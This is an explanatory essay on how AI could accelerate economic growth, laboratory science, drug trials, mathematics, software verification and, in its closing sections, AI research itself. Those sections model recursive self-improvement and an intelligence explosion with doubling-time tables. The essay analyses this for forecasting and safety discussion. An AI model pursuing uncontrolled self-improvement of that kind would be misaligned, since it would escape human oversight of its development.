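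Earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power in the US economy until about 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Electric lighting and the personal computer each took around 30 years to reach half of households. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained most after they rearranged their buildings and work around the motors, and firms may have to do something similar for AI.

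Inference Magazine estimates that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. It expects people to keep their jobs and manage teams of agents. Even if AI could do every task perfectly, firms would still need people to take legal responsibility and to deal with customers who want a human.

But firms might need to reorganise much less for a copy than they did for the electric motor. A copy could read the same files as a new employee, use the same software and report to the same manager. Firms already know how to take on staff, and Patel suggested to Sutskever in 2025 that a system able to learn on the job would join a company much as a new employee does. Inference Magazine expects most difficulties of installing AI to shrink as agents become able to work longer on their own. If so, better models would also speed up adoption.

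This reply is convincing for work that a newcomer could do from written instructions. It is weaker for jobs that people learn mainly by doing them, because AI models had only begun to improve with practice in late 2026. A firm also can't absorb a thousand new employees in a week, however clever, unless it has customers for what they make and managers to direct them.

By late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 18% of US firms used AI, and these firms employed 32% of workers. AI has spread faster than electricity did. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that most firms still used AI little or not at all. Adoption will probably be faster than for earlier technologies but slower than the growth in chips.

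### Growth by late 2026

So far, AI has affected the economy mainly through investment in building data centres. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that this investment will average about 3.6% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share than the country spent on its railway, electrification or telecoms booms.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the spending had raised GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that. GDP counts only what a country itself produces, so when an American company buys a chip from Taiwan, the increase in investment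 is offset by an equal increase in imports. The spending had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The boom also raised share prices, which leads shareholders to spend more, and including that effect brought the total to about 0.6%.

In Furman's simulation, data-centre spending raises GDP by about 0.45% by the end of 2028 if it stays 1.6% of GDP above its earlier trend, the gap it was on course to reach by the end of 2026. If the spending instead keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, the effect is about 0.7%. These figures count only the demand from building and equipping the data centres, and exclude any economic gains from using them.

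Explosive growth would have to come from what the chips produce, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". US output per hour rose by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effects of extra equipment and of working people and machines harder, and that measure grew by just 0.07%. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent rise probably has causes older than generative AI.

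These statistics could miss some of the benefit, since GDP mostly leaves out what people do with AI at home. Some firms may also be paying for AI before they see the gains. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Furman described three groups of firms in July. Some have become less productive for now because they employ many people to work out how to use AI. Most have hardly used it. Perhaps 10% have found large gains, and Furman expects others to follow even if the models stop improving.

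Furman's best guess was that growth in output per hour would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. At 2.5%, output per hour doubles in 28 years instead of 47.

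## How much faster could science and engineering go?

Copies that do existing work can raise output only up to a ceiling, which new ideas can lift. By late 2026 AI had greatly sped up parts of mathematics and software, because a computer can both do that work and check it. Laboratory science and medicine had sped up much less, since cells take days to grow and patients take months to get better or worse. Amodei nevertheless expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up that faster thinking alone probably can't achieve.

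### Why more researchers find fewer ideas each

Suppose a hundred teams look for a better battery material where one team looked before. Some of them will test the same compounds. The most promising compounds also run out first, so each later improvement takes more work. Economists usually describe both effects with a formula that Charles Jones, who later made the weak-links argument, published in 1995:

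dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, dA/dt is the rate at which new ones arrive, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work, with a lower λ meaning more duplication. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas. At λ = 0.5, doubling the flow takes four times as many researchers, and raising it tenfold takes a hundred times as many.

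The exponent φ describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, they help, as the microscope helped biologists. If it is negative, the easy discoveries are gone and each new one takes more researchers. A fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing at a steady percentage rate only if φ is at least 1, and the evidence points to a lower value. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

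Multiplying a constant research workforce by some factor shortens every stretch of discovery by the same percentage, whatever φ is. A tenfold speed-up would need 100 times as many researchers at λ = 0.5, about 22 times as many at 0.75, and 10,000 times as many at 0.25. UNESCO counted roughly 9 million full-time researchers in 2018, so a hundredfold increase across all of science would mean 900 million. Even at the high end of Li and Bye's range for leading models, the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could match the hours of only about 700 million employees, but a hundredfold increase in biology alone would need far fewer.

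The formula also treats every researcher as always busy, but a copy that has planned an experiment may have nothing useful to do until the result comes back.

### When only part of a project speeds up

If a share p of a project's time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The part of a project that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole project can go. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. A project might take 100 weeks, with 60 weeks of thinking (reading, planning, analysing, writing) and 40 weeks in the laboratory. If copies do the thinking 50 times as fast, it takes 1.2 weeks and the project takes 41.2, which is about 2.4 times faster. Making the thinking 500 times as fast hardly helps, because 40 weeks of laboratory work limit the speedup to 2.5 times. If the thinking stayed 50 times as fast and the laboratory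 work went twice as fast, the project would take 21.2 weeks, or 4.7 times faster than at the start.

Better thinking could also reduce the amount of laboratory work. If a copy plans well enough to make half the experiments unnecessary, the 40 weeks become 20 without anybody working faster. This is the best reason to expect a larger speedup than the formula seems to allow.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) applied similar reasoning to real fields, using about 207,000 research sessions and a survey of 528 scientists. If scientists made full use of today's AI, it could handle 27% to 52% of the hours in a new project, with a median of 38%, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026). By the formula, cutting those hours to zero would make a project 1.4 to 2.1 times faster. The study's own estimates are similar, at 1.41 times the output in chemistry, 1.96 in computing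 and 2.02 in statistics, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

If AI could do every step that isn't physical, the modelled gain would rise to 15 or 16 times in computing, mathematics and statistics. In biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work, the gain would be three to four times. That is above the formula's limit of 2.5, but the study measures what a fixed research budget produces rather than how quickly one project finishes. The study also doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials, so its estimate for the laboratory sciences may be too high.

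### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei lists five limits on intelligence: the pace of the outside world, missing data, complexity, human constraints and physical laws. Only physical laws are absolute, and the other limits could loosen with time. For example, AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals.

His case for a tenfold speed-up in biology rests on a small number of discoveries. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR, which edits genes. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Most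 of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so many copies could pursue hundreds at once.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. He argues that scientists have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment a certain number of times to learn things that nobody can work out by logic. Each round takes time, however many projects run in parallel.

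The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because we already know that studying CRISPR led to a useful tool. Biologists have studied plenty of other odd features of bacteria for decades without getting a tool out of them. An AI system in 1990 would have had to pick the right feature in advance, or have had enough laboratories to try them all.

Amodei argues that most of the delay in clinical trials comes from drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to tell whether it is worth having. The statistics support this, since the number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to (σ/d)², where d is the drug's average effect and σ is how much patients vary. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients.

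But a trial also has to detect harm. If a side effect occurs in one patient in a hundred, a trial that gives the drug to 320 people has a 4% chance of missing it completely. With 80 people, the chance is 45%.

Amodei's other example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID. Regulators approved them in nine months, and he thinks they could have done so in about two. Those trials finished quickly partly because so many volunteers caught the virus within weeks. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease takes years, even if the drug is excellent, because enough people have to fall ill first.

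### Objections from the laboratory

Many biologists have long argued that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more of it. Amodei replies that he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments and tells people or robots to run them, not just a tool for analysis. This answers part of the objection, since better experiments give better data. But people or robots still have to run the experiments, and designing them better doesn't give a laboratory more technicians.

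James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, has built entirely virtual automated laboratories. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports Zou's view that physical automated labs can still do only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Physical labs can also be prohibitively expensive, and a robot that handles real chemicals can hurt someone.

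A more damaging objection is that early experiments can be poor predictors of what a drug does in people. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled decisions in drug research. They found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a laboratory test's results and patients' outcomes could matter as much as a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in the number of compounds tested. A million AI copies that sort compounds with a misleading mouse test will mostly find drugs that work in mice but not in people. The same result favours Amodei if AI can develop better tests, as he expects, but somebody would have to check any new test against the results of slow human trials.

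### Mathematics

Mathematics needs almost no equipment, and AI has already made substantial progress in it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems that mathematicians cared about, from geometry to cryptography. An unreleased model had found the results, and the tokens cost very little. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

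On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven, with little human effort beyond typing the question. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

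The Xena Project found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. That leaves around 400 for mathematicians to read. Anthropic notes that people can take months or years to become confident in a new result. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles took another year to repair it.

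AI is now speeding up the checking too. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which mathematicians had expected to take years. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean, the program that checked it, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so no referee has to read those lines.

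With both proving and checking automated, very little is left to slow mathematics down, and its pace could increase far more than tenfold. In November 2026 AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Single prompts probably solve the easier problems first, though, so the next few hundred solutions may cost much more. The number of solved problems is also a poor measure of their value, because some matter far more than others, as Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* stresses. Mathematicians still have to choose questions worth asking and understand the answers well enough to use them.

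### Software

Proofs can also show that software is safe. Programmers normally test a program by trying many inputs, and they may miss one that crashes it. Formal verification proves that no input of a certain kind can crash the program, but verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. The project, run with the company Theorem, started from existing tests that feed random data to each library. Claude turned each test into an exact statement that no input could cause a memory error, then proved it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs cover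 inputs of up to 64 megabytes and total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed.

These proofs rule out memory errors in the test programs, but they don't show that a library does what its users want. A program can manage its memory correctly and still add up invoices wrongly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding exactly what to prove. They work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an interest in this being true. But it fits the experience of Epoch AI's staff, who found models weakest where nobody had written down what was wanted.

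People have also become the slow step in fixing security flaws. By May 2026 an Anthropic model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the bottleneck had become confirming the flaws, telling the maintainers and releasing repairs. Nothing physical causes that delay. Many of these projects depend on a few volunteers, and copies of the AI could do much of their checking if the volunteers trusted the copies.

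### From more ideas to more results

Social scientists who work with statistics also need little equipment, and an experiment has tested how coding agents affect their work. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) recruited researchers who didn't yet use coding agents and gave a random 400 of them two months of access to Claude Code. Over six months, these researchers started 14% more projects based on data than a control group did, but didn't submit or post more papers.

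Six months is short in a field where papers often take years, so the gain in projects may turn into papers later. The difference in AI use between the groups was also modest. For instance, 42% of those with free access used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the others. Even so, the experiment is a useful check on surveys. Researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents produced more than those who hadn't, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

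The largest survey of this kind is in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It covered 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, or about a sixth of a forty-hour week. They put most of that time into more research.

Much of the extra thinking produced ideas that were left waiting to be tested. About 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. For 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. The scientists came from online panels, which may include too many keen users of AI. Nobody checked whether the untested ideas were any good, and a long list of poor ideas does no harm if the scientist ignores it.

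Checking AI's output uses up some of the time it saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it on verification. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, doesn't expect better models to eliminate this work (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). In health and life sciences, checking a prediction can require running a laboratory experiment. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which may make breakthroughs like CRISPR less likely.

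Scientists still use AI mostly for tasks that were never the main bottleneck in research. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academics, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. In Anthropic's study, generating ideas accounted for only 4.2% of scientific sessions in Claude, although the scientists surveyed rated it the most important activity for new discoveries.

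### Medicine and the wait for patients

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. According to AJMC, the company found the drug candidate in 18 months and finished the first safety tests in people 30 months after the search began.

A small Phase 2a trial of 71 patients followed. It mainly tested whether the drug was safe and tolerable, but also measured how much air patients could blow out after a deep breath. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that after 12 weeks, this amount had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose in a single pill and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but the two groups had only 18 and 17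 people.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of a Phase 3 trial in July, and the first patient received the drug on 9 September. The trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks each. The lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things go well (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, September 2026).

Even if AI had found the molecule in an afternoon, patients would have had it only 18 months sooner. If the search and the last stage together took about five years, they would have gone 1.4 times as fast. A better AI system might help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. Historically, about one in ten drugs that entered human trials reached patients. If a better understanding of biology raised that to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs, even if no trial ran faster.

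AI companies have mostly stayed out of drug trials. Anthropic has started its own search for drugs against neglected diseases. A drug maker with a promising candidate would begin trials, but R&D World reports that one of Anthropic's leaders did not say what the company would do with one.

### Speeding up the slow steps

In the 100-week project, a tenfold speed-up would require laboratory work to go about 4.5 times as fast, even with thinking 50 times as fast. The most direct way to speed up laboratory work is to automate it. A robot can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times a technician's 40. Suppose that 25 of the 40 laboratory weeks are spent preparing samples and waiting for staff, and the other 15 growing cells. Robots could cut the 25 weeks to about 6, but growing the cells would still take 15. The whole project would then take about 22 weeks, making it 4.5 times faster, which is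 less than half the speed-up that Amodei's forecast requires.

A laboratory with more robots could run hundreds of such projects at once. Each project would take just as long, but the laboratory would finish far more of them each year. Amodei's argument relies on this kind of parallel work. Running more projects costs far more than running extra copies of the AI, because each project needs its own samples and machine time.

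Simulation could replace some experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, already saves biologists a lot of slow measurement. But it was trained on shapes that scientists had measured in the laboratory, and comparable data are hard to find for whole cells or organs. An error about one enzyme in a simulated liver could make a poisonous drug look safe. Until simulations have a long record of correct predictions, their main use will be to choose which experiments to run first. Codreanu is optimistic about using AI for that choice, which would help with the growing backlogs even if laboratories got no faster.

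Trials could go faster if regulators accepted an early sign of success, such as a blood test that reliably predicts who will recover. Amodei considers this especially important for drugs against ageing, which would otherwise need decades of follow-up. Finding such a test is slow, because researchers have to wait years to confirm that the patients it picked did better. The number of patients also limits how many trials can run at once, and more computing power doesn't change that. For example, trials of ten new drugs for a rare lung disease would have to recruit from the same few patients.

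Companies can also skip a stage of clinical trials. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico went straight from Phase 2a to Phase 3 in China, without the larger Phase 2b trial that normally comes between them. This may save a year or more if the drug works, but otherwise a few hundred patients will have spent a year on a treatment that a Phase 2b trial might have ruled out with fewer people.

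## What happens if the copies are put to work on AI research?

Copies could speed up AI research more easily than medicine or biology, because AI researchers don't have to recruit patients or grow cells. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as in the year and a half before, and AI was probably the main reason. Faster research produces better models, which can do more research. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips to test their ideas on.

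### Why AI research could come first

AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, and they can often test an idea within hours. A copy might propose a different order for a model's training text, write the code, train two small models overnight and compare their scores in the morning.

The frontier AI research workforce is also tiny, probably under 10,000 people according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. A million copies that each matched a competent engineer would give each researcher 100 assistants. AI companies already have the models, chips and code, and they can put a model to work on research before releasing it, although Anthropic is now trying a 14-day wait.

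Some of this research suits copies extremely well. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But the goal and scoring in this test are fixed, and a large part of research is deciding what to aim for.

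### The loop and its condition

If copies discover a way to run their own model with half as many operations, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and all of them can look for the next improvement. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had the basic idea in the 1950s and 60s. People now call this loop recursive self-improvement, and its most extreme form an intelligence explosion.

Each improvement adds researchers, but the next one is usually harder to find. With the number of chips held constant, the loop accelerates only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the efficiency of the algorithms. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total effort so far doubles. The next doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, but twice as many copies are there to do it. It therefore takes

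2^(1/r) / 2

times as long. Say the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, the second needs 1.4 times as much work and takes 4.2 months, the third takes 3 months and the fourth 2.1. If r is 0.5, the second needs four times as much work and takes a year, the third takes two years and the fourth takes four. At exactly 1, every doubling takes six months.

Small differences in r matter a lot over many improvements. The table gives the time for ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, if the first takes six months.

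| r | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | about 12 years |
| 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | about 3 years |
| 1.9 | under 2 years |

The last two values come from Ho and Whitfill. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that they used historical data on three subfields of AI and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Values above 1 would mean that AI research accelerates, but the paper warns that the finding relies on limited data and very simplified models. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that r is above 1 but accepts that it could be below.

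The loop can matter even if it eventually runs down. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, estimated in March 2025 that it would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten years. Better algorithms have recently let the same chips run at least three times as many copies each year. If the number of copies triples with each year of progress, three years' progress would multiply it by 27, turning 10 million copies into 270 million in a single year without new chips. Ten years' progress would multiply it by 59,000. A company would presumably use much of such a gain to make the copies smarter instead of more numerous.

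These calculations assume that copies do all of the research. If people still have to do a tenth of it, research can't go more than 10 times as fast, however many copies run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes cheaper copies, which add effort on tasks that AI can already do, from more capable ones, which also shrink the share that only people can do. If a better model cut that share from a tenth to a twentieth, the limit would rise from 10 times to 20.

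Another weakness of the estimates of r is that the researchers in the historical data had more chips to work with almost every year, so some of the progress attributed to their effort may have come from the chips.

### Experiments need chips

Many ideas in AI seem promising but fail when somebody trains a model with them. A company has to run experiments to find out which ones work, and extra copies use compute that could go to those experiments. If a company uses 10% of its chips for research copies and 40% for experiments, it can double the copies only by giving up a quarter of the experiments, or by taking chips from training or from customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts compute for experiments, for running copies and for training as separate bottlenecks, along with human labour and data.

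How badly this limits the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and compute are substitutes, so extra researchers can make up for missing chips. In a second model, which allows for the growing size of the best AI systems, they are complements, so extra researchers soon run out of useful work without more chips.

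The two models differ in how they measure growth in research compute. If a company's research compute grows a hundredfold but its largest AI model also takes a hundred times as much compute to train, the company can run a hundred times as many small experiments but no more full-sized ones. This is a huge increase under the baseline model and no increase under the second. Which is right depends on how often results from small AI models hold in large ones. In one Anthropic project, copies of Claude studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the copies closed 97% using about $18,000 of compute. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

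More data of the same type might not settle the matter. There are only a few leading companies, and they have tended to hire researchers and buy chips at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has the same problem. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August as staff used more agents, but OpenAI's stock of chips had also grown a lot.

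People who expect a fast loop can reasonably reply that a more efficient algorithm reduces the compute needed for experiments as well as for running copies, so the same chips can test more ideas. Copies could also spend a long time checking each experiment for mistakes before it starts, or watch it continuously and stop it once the result is clear. These savings could be large at first, since people often waste compute on runs with bugs. But a company that wants to know how a change affects its largest model still has to train a model close to that size.

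### A company with slower researchers

Suppose two AI companies have identical chips. The first has 1,000 ordinary researchers. The second has 200 who think and work at a tenth of the normal speed, so it has a fiftieth as much research labour. Hardly anyone would expect the second company to keep up, though it would if compute were all that mattered. Its chips would often sit idle or run badly chosen experiments while somebody took two weeks to find a bug that the first company fixed in a day.

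Today's AI companies would in turn look slow next to a company with fifty times as much research labour. The argument is that it would be an odd coincidence if labour mattered enormously up to the amount companies have now and then stopped mattering.

The first half of the argument is convincing, but the second half doesn't follow from it. The table uses the production function from the growth section, with labour and compute weighted equally and the chips unchanged.

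| Elasticity | Research output with a fiftieth of the labour | Research output with fifty times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% of normal | 2 times normal |
| 1 | 14% of normal | 7 times normal |
| 2 | 33% of normal | 16 times normal |

The slow company does worst in the first row, where extra labour also helps least. So even someone who is sure that slow researchers would be a disaster has no particular reason to expect large gains from fast ones. It isn't very surprising that the two go together, because companies choose how many people to hire for the chips they have, and they would stop hiring at around the point where another researcher was worth less than the chips the same money could buy.

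However, companies can hire more people, but they can't pay anyone to think ten times as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a company whose staff live in a "time warp bubble", where ten days pass for each day outside. Speeding up the same employees tenfold would avoid the problems of hiring ten times as many, who would get in each other's way and each need time to learn the work. Hiring decisions are therefore weak evidence of how much speed is worth, and the thought experiment remains somewhat persuasive.

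### Slow contact with real problems

Even with unlimited chips, AI companies can run quick tests only on work that a computer can score. To learn whether a change improves a model's advice on disputed insurance claims, a company has to let the model advise real clients and wait for the disputes to end. More copies can handle more disputes at once, but they don't make the disputes end sooner.

If this objection is right, the loop could run for years and still produce models that are very good at mathematics and code but not much better at the office work that Epoch AI's staff tested. That would limit the economic effects but might not stop the loop. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which AI is still a long way from doing most jobs but is especially good at coding and AI research, the only skills the loop needs. People also learn from far fewer examples than current models do, and enough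 research could remove part of the obstacle by finding ways for models to learn more from each example.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the people.

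The company followed this in November with estimates of how often agents finish a task without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered even more than its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The true improvement would be larger than measured if researchers had started to hand over harder work, and smaller if they had learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

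If OpenAI's researchers did nothing but two- to four-hour tasks, and the 46% took none of their time, they would get through 1/0.54, or 1.85 times as much work. If explaining and checking every task took a tenth of the time needed to do it by hand, that would fall to 1.56 times. Research also depends on compute. If labour and compute are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, research output rises with the square root of labour, so OpenAI's research would go about 1.25 to 1.36 times as fast.

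OpenAI's survey of its researchers points to a similar figure. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the coding agents. If a team with agents does as well with 60% of its people, the agents multiply its labour by 1.67, which makes research 1.29 times as fast. By the answer about compute, research is 1.2 times as fast. The question was hypothetical, and people who enjoy working with agents may overrate them. On the other hand, the success rates leave out tasks that agents finish with help, and more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the months before September needed at least one intervention.

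Spending suggests the staff find agents increasingly useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 a day. Part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models.

People still do most of the planning. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks. Anthropic has some early evidence that models are getting better at choosing what to do next. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice in a session with Claude, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the two choices. It preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51%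 of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, but they do show that models improved on the same test.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

The best outside evidence on overall speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change and tentatively attributed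 about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

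An acceleration can also have other causes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own version of the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, long before agents could do much research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

Still, many well-informed people had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report.

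Anthropic's measures of individual productivity are higher than any of these figures, as expected if research also depends on compute. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain, since more code isn't the same as more progress. If coding and everything else a researcher does matter equally, and only coding has sped up, eight times the code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. If half of the new code is padding, the researcher is twice as productive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

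### Better algorithms or more chips?

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation they took.

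This supports the case for a fast loop. If better models come mainly from better ideas, and not from ever larger training runs, copies could keep improving them on the chips a company already has. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent, because the cost of the final training run doesn't include the experiments that showed how to do it so cheaply. AI companies found their ideas while their stock of chips was growing three- or fourfold a year, according to 80,000 Hours. Nobody yet knows how many ideas they would find if it stopped growing.

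Kaplan's statement also affects how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If algorithms supply a share a of normal progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve

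(1 + a) / a

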